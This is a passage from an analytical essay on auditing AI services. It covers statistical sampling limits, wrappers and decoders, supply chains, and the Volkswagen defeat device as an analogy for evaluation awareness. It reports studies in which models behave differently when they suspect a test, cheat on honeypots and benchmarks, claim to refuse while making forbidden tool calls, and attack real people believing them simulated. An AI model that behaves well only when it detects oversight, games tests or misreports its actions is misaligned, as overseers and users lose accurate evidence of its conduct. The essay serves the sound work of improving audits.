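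Now suppose interest rates jump and one question in 20 concerns switching. The failure rate rises from 0.01% to 5%, although nobody has changed the chatbot. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, studies inputs that are rare in testing but common in use, such as snow for a self-driving car tested mostly in dry weather. If a share ε of test questions can reveal the fault, the auditor needs about ln(1/η)/ε questions to limit the chance of missing it to η. Here ε is 0.01%, so with η at 5% she would need about 30,000 questions to have a 95% chance of asking even one about switching.

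A more sophisticated analysis of the same 3,000 answers would not solve the problem. Srivastava proves that any method of estimating the failure rate in use from a random sample of m test questions has an average error of at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)<sup>m</sup> on some systems, where δ is the share of revealing questions in real use and L is how much more often the system fails on them. With the bank's figures (ε = 1/10,000, δ = 1/20, L = 1), the error is at least 0.9 percentage points, nine times the limit on the certificate.

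### Averages and claims about every input

Random samples work well for measuring rates and differences between rates. If a hiring tool selects 40% of 1,500 men and 30% of 1,500 women, the gap is 10 percentage points, give or take about 3.4. Rare failures barely affect this result, and the auditor doesn't need to know how the tool works. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* finds no clear need for more than black-box access in such a case, provided the auditor knows which population of applicants the test should represent.

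The same paper gives two examples of rules that cover every possible input. One limits the worst harm that any input can cause, and the other requires the system to treat every pair of similar people similarly. A single bad answer or badly treated pair proves a violation. An auditor who has seen 3,000 good answers still doesn't know whether the system breaks the rule on an untested input, and a language model accepts more inputs than anyone could test.

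Some claims fall between an average and a guarantee for every input. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, consider the claim that a system performs well enough for every group of inputs above a chosen size. Their auditor places imaginary bets against groups she suspects, choosing each group based on earlier results. If the claim is true, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 20 is at most 5%. She can therefore stop and reject the claim as soon as her stake has grown 20-fold, sometimes after as few as 20 answers. A pass shows that the system performs well enough for all such groups only if her strategy would eventually have found a failing group if one existed.

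### The claim that a clean sample supports

If everything went well, the bank's auditor could sign the following statement:

> Between 2 and 6 March, the auditor drew 3,000 questions independently and at random from those that customers typed into the bank's app in February. She sent each question once through the current version of the app, using ordinary test accounts. Two reviewers read the answers as displayed and found none harmful under the attached criteria. This was the only attempt. If the reviewers missed no harmful answers, the auditor has 95% confidence that this version of the app, with the same settings, gives harmful answers to fewer than 0.1% of questions drawn in the same way.

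## Wrappers and decoders: what happens after the sampling point

The bank's auditor could sign that statement because she read each answer on the screen that a customer would see. Most auditors read outputs earlier in the chain, usually at the API, and a clean sample there leaves a gap in the reasoning:

1. The auditor reads outputs at one point in the chain.
2. Components after that point determine what the user receives.
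3. A property that the auditor finds at the sampling point carries over to the delivered output only if the later components preserve it.
4. The auditor has not shown that they preserve it.

Therefore, the audit has not established that the delivered output has the property.

The first two premises describe almost any AI service, and the third is nearly a definition. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to either show that the later components preserve the property or move the sampling point to the end of the chain. The conclusion allows that the delivered output may still have the property, and that a filter may even have made it better than what the auditor read.

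An auditor can often reasonably presume that later components preserve the averages she measured. Wang and colleagues found that the gap between APIs and chat websites was usually small. But it was large for one model's flattery score, and an auditor who had seen only the API results could not have known about that exception.

### The delivered output as D(W(M(x)))

The chain fits on one line:

delivered output = D(W(M(x)))

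Here x is what the user submits, M is the model, and M(x) is the model's raw output. W is the wrapper, the software around the model that changes its inputs or outputs or chooses which model answers. D is the decoder, which turns the result into what the user receives. In the earlier formula B = f(M, S, C), W and D are part of S.

A wrapper also acts before the model runs, for example by adding a system prompt, so W(M(x)) is shorthand for the output of the model running inside its wrapper. An auditor who sends x straight to the model sees M(x), which may never occur in the product because the model there receives a longer input.

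Some components preserve one property but not another. The bank's app trims long answers, so it only deletes text. If none of the model's answers contains an account number, none of the trimmed answers does either. But if every answer mentions the payment break, some trimmed answers may not. With a component that only adds text, the payment break stays in, but an account number could appear. An auditor who knows that the app only deletes text could certify the absence of account numbers without examining the app.

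In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) describe a hiring tool built on other companies' services as f(x) = h(x, f₁(x), …, fₙ(x)), where f₁ to fₙ are the outside services, such as one that extracts text from CVs, and h is the tool's own model. Because h receives x as well as the services' outputs, it can use information that a service removed. If one service deletes applicants' names but the tool also reads the original CV, an audit of that service doesn't show whether names affect the decision.

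### What a wrapper can change

A short passage in the system prompt can change how safely a model behaves. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models as agents with simulated tools for tasks such as querying patient records. They made requests that the models should have refused, often worded to manipulate them, and counted the runs in which the model attempted no forbidden tool call. They ran each model under three versions of the system prompt. One was the base prompt, and the other two added a few lines at the end, either telling the model to check that each action was authorised or encouraging it to use tools freely.

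| Runs with no forbidden tool call | No extra lines | Check authorisation | Use tools freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |

An auditor who tested GPT-5.2 with the cautious prompt would have seen it avoid forbidden calls in 73% of runs, but a company that deployed the same weights with the third prompt would have seen this in 16% of runs. A prompt's effect is also hard to predict from its wording. Encouraging DeepSeek to use tools made it safer on this measure, mainly because it called fewer tools overall.

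Claude's high score has a similar explanation. With no extra lines in the prompt, it called no tool in 74% of runs. When Cartagena and Teixeira counted only runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls in just 11% to 24% of them. A product that makes the model use a tool for every request could therefore lose most of Claude's advantage. Ordinary customers rarely make requests like those tested, so these figures are a poor guide to average behaviour, but they show how much a safety result can depend on the wrapper.

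Conversely, filters can make a deployed system safer than the model's attempted actions suggest. Cartagena and Teixeira also ran the agents with software that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from what the tools returned. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, but the share of runs in which a model attempted one and then revealed personal data fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. An auditor who counted only the attempts would have missed this drop.

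Retrieval and routing can together make a system respond differently to the same words. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* describes a hypothetical employee who tells a workplace support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". The system retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and a classifier from an outside supplier uses them to label the case a mental health crisis. That label triggers a crisis plan, and the employee ends up with a formal report on file. If an auditor typed the same sentence from a new test account, the system would have no messages to retrieve and might give only a sympathetic reply.

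### From scores to decisions

Suppose a lender uses a model to give loan applicants credit scores. In group A, half the applicants score 55 and half score 65. In group B, everyone scores 60. Both groups average 60, so an auditor who compares the averages finds no difference. The lender then approves everyone who scores at least 60, so it approves 50% of group A and 100% of group B.

| Lowest score approved | Group A approved | Group B approved |
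|---|---|---|
| 55 | 100% | 100% |
| 60 | 50% | 100% |
| 65 | 50% | 0% |

The model and its scores are the same in every row. Only the decoder differs, which here is a single number in the lender's software. Raising that number from 60 to 65 turns a rule that favours group B into one that rejects everyone in the group.

New York City faced this problem when it wrote the rules for Local Law 144, because many hiring tools produce scores and leave the cut-off to the employer. The first draft compared the groups' average scores. The city Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) records that the department proposed a second version in December 2022. That version replaced the averages with the share of each group scoring above the median of the whole sample, and the final rule kept this test, according to Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial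 Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*.

But the median is only one possible cut-off. In the credit example, the median is 60. Half of group A scores above it and nobody in group B does, so the city's calculation would show a disadvantage for group B. But a lender that approves scores of 60 and over turns away half of group A and nobody in group B. Which group appears disadvantaged depends entirely on whether a score of exactly 60 counts as a pass.

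In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) found less extreme cases in real data. A recruitment company gave them ten models' scores for 77,460 candidates, along with the candidates' gender and ethnicity, so they had 20 combinations of model and attribute to check. The company used a cut-off of 50 out of 100. The researchers applied a common American rule of thumb that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's.

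In 16 of the 20 combinations, testing at the median and at the company's cut-off gave the same verdict for every group. In three of the other four, testing at the median missed a disparity that appeared at the company's cut-off. For one model, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median, which passes, and 0.75 at the company's cut-off, which fails. Comparing averages would have flagged no disparity in any of the four. Filippi and colleagues recommend testing at the company's cut-off if the auditor knows it, and otherwise looking across the whole range of scores.

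*Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same in every group. The same share of each group then scores above any given number, so any single cut-off approves the same share of each group.

They measure how far a model falls short by averaging the gap in approval rates over all possible cut-offs. In the credit example, scores run from 0 to 100, and the gap is 50 percentage points for cut-offs between 55 and 65 and zero elsewhere, so the average is only 5 points. The average gap can therefore be small even when the gap at the lender's cut-off is large. Even an average gap of zero protects applicants only if the decoder uses nothing but the score. A lender that sets a higher cut-off in some postcodes can bring the disparity back if the two groups tend to live in different places.

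### From outputs to pictures and actions

A decoder can also mislead people without changing the model's figures. Suppose the bank's model compares two mortgages that cost £950 and £1,000 a month, and a decoder draws the figures as a bar chart. If the decoder starts the axis at £900, the second bar is twice as tall as the first. An auditor who read the model's output would find both figures correct, but a customer glancing at the chart might think one mortgage costs twice as much as the other.

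An auditor can read the wrong part of an agent's output. An agent typically produces text for the user and structured calls for software to carry out, and the two can conflict. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's examples, a model said it had to follow data protection protocols while making forbidden calls to query clinical data and export a document. Even with the cautious system prompt, they found 219 runs, about 5%, in which a model refused in its text but also made a forbidden call. With the prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its text 266 times and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of those runs. Sometimes it replaced personal data with placeholders in the text but put the real values in the call.

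The order of events matters too. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes models that decline a request in words after issuing the call to retrieve the material, when it is too late for the refusal to stop the retrieval.

An auditor who tests a model in plain chat sees no tool calls. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matched requests, first in plain chat and then with tools available. When a model had refused a harmful request in chat, the matched request with tools led to an unsafe tool call in 10% to 52% of cases, depending on the model. Command R 7B, which had the lowest rate, rarely called tools in response to harmful requests, but every such call it made was unsafe.

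All five models were well behind the best available in 2026. The requests in the second version named the tools, and this wording may explain part of the difference. However, when Cartagena and Teixeira compared requests that named tools with requests that described only the goal, the wording made a significant difference for only one of their six models.

Auditors can deal with much of this by connecting the product's own tools and reading the calls as well as the text. But a call is only an attempt to act. The bank's payment software might reject a requested transfer, or carry out a harmless-looking request in an unexpected way, so the auditor would also have to check what happened to the account.

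### Components from several companies

The bank probably built few of its chatbot's components itself. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) defines an AI supply chain as the network of actors and components that contribute to developing and deploying AI. The chain runs from chipmakers and the people who label training data to the users of finished products. A company is upstream of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's work on AI.

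An auditor has to know what the later components are before showing that they preserve a property. Hopkins and colleagues point out that a company generally knows its direct suppliers but may know little about its suppliers' suppliers, or about how they depend on each other. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) likewise notes that companies often disclose little about their upstream and downstream dependencies. The model developer's auditor may never see the bank's app, and the bank's auditor may not know about a filter the developer applies.

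A downstream company may also retrain the model, which changes M itself. Hopkins and colleagues studied this with more than 10,000 image classifiers that distinguished water birds from land birds. They trained the original models to treat pictures with water and land backgrounds alike, to varying degrees and under several definitions of fairness, and then fine-tuned each model's last layer. The fairness of the original models did not necessarily carry over to the retrained ones. However, the more strictly the original training had enforced fairness, the worse the trade-off between accuracy and fairness was after retraining. A buyer could therefore accept lower accuracy in return for a certified property that the finished product no longer has.

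Errors can also build up from one company to the next. Suppose the lender has to tell rejected applicants what would have changed the decision. The lender knows how its own software uses the credit score, but it relies on the supplier of the score to explain how income affects it. Each explanation is an approximation. For a chain of d models, Hopkins and colleagues prove a limit on the expected squared error of the combined explanation, E₁:

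E₁ ≤ C<sup>d−1</sup>E<sub>d</sub> + K(1 + C + … + C<sup>d−2</sup>)

E<sub>d</sub> is the error in the explanation from the company furthest upstream, while C and K are constants that depend on the models and on how noisy the explanations are. If C is 2, and K and E<sub>d</sub> are both 1, the limit is 3 for two models, 7 for three and 15 for four. These limits are worst cases, but simulations with small networks showed the same tendency. The combined explanations pointed people in a different direction from explanations of the whole system, and people who followed them needed more effort to change the outcome. Applicants could therefore get poor advice even if an auditor had approved every company's explanation as reasonably accurate.

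### Abstraction errors

Brundage and colleagues describe four kinds of abstraction error, the mistake of judging the whole from one part. An auditor might test a company's best-behaved system and overlook a riskier one, or assume that a company with a secure public product also protects its model weights. The other two kinds, configuration drift and "safe components, unsafe assembly", arise directly from wrappers and decoders.

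Configuration drift occurs when the auditor tests one set-up and customers use another, even though both have the same weights. Engineers might relax a filter, connect a new tool, or change the routing for some users or at certain times of day. The mismatch can exist from the start if the auditor tests a staging version, where engineers try out changes before release. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to establish that the tested configuration matches the live one and will stay stable long enough for the conclusions to hold.

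Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe when combined, as in the bank's chatbot. The model would pass a test of its advice and the app would pass a test of whether it displays text accurately, but together they lose the paragraph about the payment break. Testing either component more thoroughly would not reveal the problem, because each works as intended.

Conversely, Brundage and colleagues note that strong controls can keep a service low-risk even when the model inside it has worrying abilities or tendencies. Neither a good nor a poor result for the model alone therefore shows how risky the service is.

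They propose auditing the company as a whole and monitoring its configurations continuously, which they concede is hard to achieve. An easier safeguard, which they also recommend, is for every finding to list its assumptions and lapse when a key one stops being true. The developer's auditor could write that her result assumes customers see each answer in full. The bank would then know that trimming the answers had invalidated it.

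### Sampling at the user's end

The strongest reply to the argument is that the auditor should read what users receive. If she samples D(W(M(x))), no component remains between her and the user, so the second premise no longer applies.

This reply works for a fixed decoder. The 3/n limit doesn't depend on how the system produces its answers, so it applies to the whole chain as well as to the model alone. An auditor who samples the lender's decisions will see that it approves about 50% of group A and 100% of group B, even if she doesn't know about the cut-off. An auditor who reads the bank's app will see that the paragraph about the payment break is missing.

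Sampling at the user's end has practical limits. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* points out that audits of finished applications can detect a bad outcome without revealing which component caused it or who should fix it. They can also miss components that run only under certain conditions, such as the crisis classifier in the workplace chatbot.

Suppliers face a further difficulty because their customers may use the same product in different ways. A company that sells credit scores to 40 lenders may face 40 different cut-offs, some of them not yet chosen. Its auditor could certify that the scores have the same distribution in every group, which protects applicants whatever single cut-off a lender applies. Otherwise, the auditor should limit the claim to the scores and leave each lender to audit its own decisions.

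In some cases, even sampling at the user's end doesn't answer the argument. If the system treats the auditor differently from customers, she doesn't see the outputs they get. If the lender raises its cut-off from 60 to 65 the day after the audit, a correct finding that it approves everyone in group B becomes false.

In other cases the user combines the system's outputs into the final result. Suppose a customer wants to borrow £200,000 at a fixed 5% and asks the bank's chatbot for the monthly payment. The chatbot says it is assuming a 30-year mortgage and correctly answers £1,074. A week later she asks how long mortgages usually last, and it answers 25 years, or 300 months. She multiplies the two figures and budgets for about £322,000 in total. The real total would be about £351,000 over 25 years or £387,000 over 30. An auditor who read both answers on the customer's screen would have approved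 them, because the bank never displayed the wrong total. To find the mistake, the auditor would have to watch customers plan their mortgages and check the totals they reached, which is closer to a user study than to an output audit.

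## Recognising the test in cars and in AI models

If the chatbot behaves better when the bank's auditor asks the questions, she could read every answer on a customer's own screen and still certify a service that customers never get. Car regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. They call the cause a defeat device, which is a mechanism that makes a product comply when tested and relaxes compliance in ordinary use.

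### What counts as a defeat device

*How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) divides a defeat device into two parts. A monitor checks whether conditions rule out a test, and a modifier changes the car's behaviour when they do. For example, from 1991 to 1995 General Motors sold Cadillacs whose engine software enriched the fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on. Laboratories tested cars with the air conditioning off, so a car with it on could not be under test. The richer mixture cured a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide emissions above the limit. General Motors had to pay an $11 million fine and recall the cars.

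The monitor can be crude as long as its only mistake is to treat ordinary driving as a test. A Cadillac on the road with its air conditioning off ran cleaner than it needed to, which did General Motors little harm. If the car had run dirty in the laboratory, the company could have lost its approval.

US regulations define a defeat device as an auxiliary emission control device that makes the emission controls less effective in conditions one would reasonably expect in normal use. They make four exceptions:

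- the official test already includes substantially the same conditions;
- the vehicle needs the device as protection against damage or accident;
- the device does no more than starting the engine requires;
- the device is only for emergency vehicles.

The EU definition is similar but adds a reference to purpose. It covers any element of design that senses temperature, speed or "any other parameter" for the purpose of changing how the emission controls work, and that makes them less effective in normal use. Lady Justice Cockerill (2026) quotes this definition in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others* and calls it less than helpful. EU law also has an exception for protecting the engine and operating the vehicle safely.

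The engine exception exists because a rule against ever reducing emission controls could wreck engines. Feeding exhaust gas back into a diesel engine lowers its output of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm people's lungs, but produces more soot. But the exception also gives a carmaker with a dirty engine an obvious excuse.

### How Volkswagen passed

In the American laboratory test, the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a published speed profile. The city version covers 11.04 miles in about 31 minutes. Publishing the conditions lets any laboratory repeat the test fairly, but it also lets a carmaker write software that recognises when the car is being tested.

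According to Contag and colleagues' reconstruction, Volkswagen's software started each journey in test mode, provided that temperatures and air pressure were within limits that almost any journey met. It then tracked distance against time. The software stored an upper and a lower curve for each of up to seven known tests, and switched to its road settings once the car had strayed outside the curves for every test. The documentation called the test mode the "customer-specific acoustic condition", which wrongly suggested that it had to do with noise.

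The switch could change the fuel injection and the amount of exhaust gas that the engine recirculated. Volkswagen had a reason to recirculate less, because recirculation increases soot, which wears out the filter that traps it. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, the filter would have lasted 50,000 miles at normal load, but Volkswagen had to make it last 120,000.

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. They found, without needing to see any software, that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for NOx and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit on most routes. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit.

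They published the results in May 2014. California's air regulator and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked Volkswagen for an explanation, and the company blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. It recalled cars that December to update their software, but California's tests the following spring showed little improvement. The regulators then told Volkswagen they would not approve its 2016 diesels until it could explain the gap. In September 2015, the company admitted it had installed a defeat device.

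EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the number of affected American vehicles at about 590,000, from model years 2009 to 2016. The 2.0-litre cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx and the 3.0-litre cars up to nine times. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to resolve civil claims, on top of a multibillion-dollar settlement over the 2.0-litre cars. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak* reports that the company admitted 11 million vehicles were affected worldwide and has paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation.

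### Defeat devices in the code

Contag and colleagues later looked for the device in the software itself. They wrote a program that searches firmware, the software stored in an engine's controller, for Volkswagen's test curves. They ran it on 926 firmware images from Volkswagen's repair portal and from hobbyists who modify their cars, and found a potential defeat device in 406 (44%). The share of cars with one could be quite different, because the images were not a random sample and some cars have many firmware versions. The devices are only potential ones because the program checked their effect on just one part of the engine's behaviour.

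The controllers came from Bosch, which supplies them to many carmakers. The researchers found strong evidence that Bosch had written the mechanism and that Volkswagen had enabled it by setting constants in the code. As with the lender's credit score, the company that buys the component sets a number that determines what the finished product does.

They also found a simpler device in the Fiat 500X. Once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, the car cleaned its NOx trap less often, which saved fuel and let more NOx out. The European laboratory test lasted just under 20 minutes, so the software could wait until the test was over without having to recognise it. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a laboratory test or that they used emission controls only during one.

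### Temperature and the question of purpose

Controls that depend on temperature are harder to judge. Recirculated exhaust gas can leave deposits in a cold engine, so many carmakers recirculated less of it outside a certain range of air temperatures, known as a thermal window. European laboratories tested cars at between 20 and 30 °C, well inside the usual window. A thermal window might therefore be sensible engineering, a way to pass the test, or both.

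In July 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on such a window, which was part of an update Volkswagen had issued to remove its original defeat device. The update kept recirculation fully effective only between 15 and 33 °C, and much of Europe is colder than that for most of the year. The court held that the window was also a defeat device. It ruled that a carmaker can rely on the engine exception only to prevent an immediate risk of damage that would make the car hazardous to drive, and never for a device that would have to operate for most of the year.

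Four years later, the High Court in London took a different approach in claims by about 1.6 million owners of diesel cars. Cockerill describes how far apart the two sides were. Under the owners' interpretation, a car would contain a prohibited device if it briefly recirculated a fraction of a percentage point less exhaust gas at −10 °C, which would have included almost every diesel car of the period. Some manufacturers' arguments came close to allowing anything as long as the car passed the test.

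The High Court sided mostly with the manufacturers in *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* on 10 July 2026. According to the court's summary, a defeat device must sense some parameter of the test, and its purpose must be to make the emissions controls work better when it senses a test. The owners had to show this intention, and evidence that the controls worked less well on the road was not enough.

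The owners' lawyers, Leigh Day (2026), count three vehicles with prohibited devices among the 20 sample vehicles. One was a Mercedes with a special setting for coolant temperature, and two were Peugeot-Citroëns. Under a broader definition, the court would have found more devices, including some in cars from every lead manufacturer. The law may still change, because the owners' lawyers intend to appeal, and Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026) reports that Mercedes and the owner of Peugeot and Citroën were considering appeals too.

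Both sides agreed that the emissions limit for these cars applied only during the official test. The ban on defeat devices was therefore the main legal link between a car's emissions in the laboratory and its emissions on the road, and on the High Court's reading that link was weak. A car could pass the test and pollute much more outside it without breaking any rule, provided nobody had designed it to detect the test.

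The broader approach is the better model for a certificate. People who rely on a certificate want to know what the product does in use, and a gap between test and use harms them just as much when it is accidental. Purpose matters when a court decides whom to punish. A rule based on effects does, however, need a tolerance and a list of conditions, or every product will fail it, as nearly happened under the owners' reading.

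### How regulators changed the tests

A week after it accused Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would screen cars for defeat devices. It told manufacturers that it might test their cars under any conditions reasonably expected in normal use, which made it much harder to write curves for every test.

The EU added an on-road test, which became compulsory for newly approved types of car in September 2017. A car must drive in traffic with measuring equipment attached, and its NOx may exceed the laboratory limit only by a set factor, at first 2.1 and later 1.43. That factor is the tolerance that the ban on defeat devices lacked. The test still applies only within certain conditions, such as a range of temperatures, which software could in principle detect, but it covers far more of real driving than a single speed profile does.

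Since 2016, carmakers seeking EU approval have also had to describe the strategies their software uses to vary emission controls, and justify any that reduce them. American rules already required such disclosure before the scandal, but Volkswagen left its device out. Disclosure rules therefore work mainly on companies willing to be honest. When other companies fail to disclose a strategy, regulators can prove that offence without settling what the software was for.

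The latest change is in Euro 7, the EU's new emissions standard, which will require cars to track their own exhaust emissions during use and make the data available. The regulation, adopted in 2024, set start dates of 29 November 2026 for newly approved types of car and van and 29 November 2027 for all new cars and vans. This on-board monitoring covers the whole life of the car, but the manufacturer builds the monitor, so regulators will still need their own measurements.

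### AI models that notice a test

In *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026), the "Volkswagen problem" is the problem of making safety evaluations proof against deception. A dishonest AI company could copy Volkswagen and write software that recognises an auditor. But an AI model can also recognise a test without such software, an ability known as evaluation awareness. It can pick up the same clues in a scenario that a person would, such as a confidential file left conveniently open or a company that doesn't seem to exist.

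The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, describes one such test in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of its runs, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. One of them, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, noted in its reasoning that its scenario was probably fictional.

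These observations depend on what the model writes while it reasons. A model may also register a test without writing anything about it, which an output audit cannot detect. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests, reports that researchers examining the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview found signs that it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

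### Noticing a test and behaving differently

Noticing a test is only the monitor half of a defeat device. An audit goes wrong if the model also behaves differently as a result, and a little algebra separates the two. Suppose the auditor's questions resemble customers' questions except that some of them look like a test. Let

- a be the share of the auditor's questions that the model takes for a test,
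- b be the share of customers' questions that it takes for a test,
- t be its failure rate when it believes it is being tested,
- u be its failure rate when it doesn't.

The auditor measures at + (1 − a)u, and customers experience bt + (1 − b)u. Subtracting one from the other gives

delivered rate − measured rate = (a − b)(u − t)

There is no gap if the model takes auditors' and customers' questions for tests equally often (a − b = 0). There is also none if its beliefs about tests don't affect its behaviour (u − t = 0), even if it spots every test. The table applies this to the bank's chatbot, using invented failure rates and assuming that the chatbot takes 5% of customers' questions for tests.

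| | Auditor's questions taken for a test | Failure rate if it suspects a test | Failure rate otherwise | Auditor measures | Customers experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged questions, better behaviour under test | 96% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.18% | 1.9% |
| Customers' real questions, better behaviour under test | 5% | 0.1% | 2% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Staged questions, same behaviour | 96% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
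| Staged questions, worse behaviour under test | 96% | 2% | 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The 96% that AISI found is evidence only about whether models recognise a test, so most of the argument is about how they behave once they suspect one.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied behaved worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable situations from real use (last row of the table). The tests were long tasks in which an agent ran into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide what to do.

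They then varied what they told the agents. Saying that a task was an evaluation made no significant difference, but saying what it was meant to measure made a large one. Correct and incorrect statements of the objective moved the results in opposite directions. The models that most often guessed the objective wrongly also had the largest gaps between tests and real use. For example, an agent that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might ignore a warning it would have heeded in real use. Behaviour in tests seems to depend on what the model thinks the examiner wants, and a more capable model may guess better.

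There is already a hint of this. In the LessWrong forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a honeypot, a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when one added line said that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This was a few days' work on one honeypot, and peralice calls it very tentative.

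The same post describes an apparent practical consequence. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of the honeypots the author's group had built, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming benchmark with unintended, exploitable flaws. An auditor who used only the honeypots would have underestimated its tendency to cheat.

Anthropic's own figures also cover whether noticing a test affected the model's behaviour. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined each transcript of an automated audit, and another model scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score on 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little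 or nothing about how the choices changed. The model might have been more careful in those transcripts, or less careful because it thought nothing was real. Without knowing the direction and size of the effect, nobody can correct the audit's results for it.

AISI found no sabotage when it put earlier Claude models through scenarios in which they could have undermined safety research, but it also found that models could reliably tell such tests from real use when asked. The clean result may therefore mean that the models had no tendency to sabotage, or that they recognised the scenarios as tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagreed in October 2026 over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew that someone was evaluating them.

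Models also mistake reality for a test, which can be more dangerous. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the evaluation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so the belief that it was in a test cannot fully explain its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning says the situation is simulated. That seems right, because a model that harms people whenever it believes they are imaginary will eventually harm real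 people by mistake.

The second row of the table suggests that an auditor can make her tests hard for the model to recognise by sending real customers' questions through ordinary-looking accounts. OpenAI's method of having a new model answer old conversations relies on the same idea. This approach works well for everyday failures, such as bad mortgage advice, but is much less useful for sabotage or help with weapons. Real conversations contain few suitable cases of these, so the auditor has to stage them, which makes the tests that matter most for catastrophic risk the easiest to recognise.

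For staged tests, she can at least measure u − t by running each scenario with and without clues that it is a test, as peralice did. If the results agree, awareness probably matters little. But if the model already suspects a test in 96% of runs, she has few unsuspecting runs to compare, and adding a line that announces a benchmark can hardly make the model more suspicious.

### Where the comparison with cars fails

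For AI models, as for cars, a good result under recognisable test conditions is weak evidence of performance under other conditions, and testing more often under the same conditions doesn't help. Volkswagen's cars would have passed the laboratory test however many times it was run. The remedy that worked for cars was to measure them where people use them, and it applies to AI models too.

Intent is the clearest difference. Someone at Bosch wrote the code for the acoustic condition, and someone at Volkswagen set its constants. An AI developer could produce similar behaviour unintentionally by repeatedly keeping whichever version of a model does best on its tests, since one way to do well is to recognise the tests. The High Court's definition of a defeat device would probably not cover this, and neither would an AI rule that copied it. Disclosure would also be harder, because an AI developer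 would have to find out by experiment what its model responds to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers chose the conditions under which their software changed the controls, so the company could have listed them.

The car test was also the same each time. The software needed curves for each known test, so a regulator could defeat it by driving a different route. A language model doesn't need an exact match, because it can recognise the style of a test it has never seen. Changing the questions may therefore achieve little if every new scenario still reads like something an examiner wrote.

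Car emissions are also easier to measure than harmful advice. NOx is a physical quantity with a legal limit, and any competent laboratory can check another's figure. The Volkswagens exceeded the limit by so much that testing two cars was enough to raise suspicion. Deciding whether a chatbot's advice is harmful takes judgement, and AI graders can miss half the harmful cases. Confirming a failure rate of 0.1% also takes thousands of answers. However, questioning a chatbot is far cheaper than testing a car on California's roads.

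Even for cars, it is hard to say what causes a gap. In the English case, experts had the engine software and results from laboratory and road tests, but the High Court found none of their methods for isolating the effect of one setting on NOx entirely satisfactory. The sample vehicles, which dated from 2012 to 2017, were at least still available, and for the trial in 2025 the parties restored old versions of the software and tested them again. AI services change much faster, and their providers often withdraw old models within a year or two. An outsider who suspects that last year's model behaved better for its auditors than for its customers will often be unable to test it.

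## Answers prepared for the auditor

Volkswagen's software had to detect a test from speed and distance. A company that already knows which questions come from the auditor can prepare its answers without having to detect the audit.

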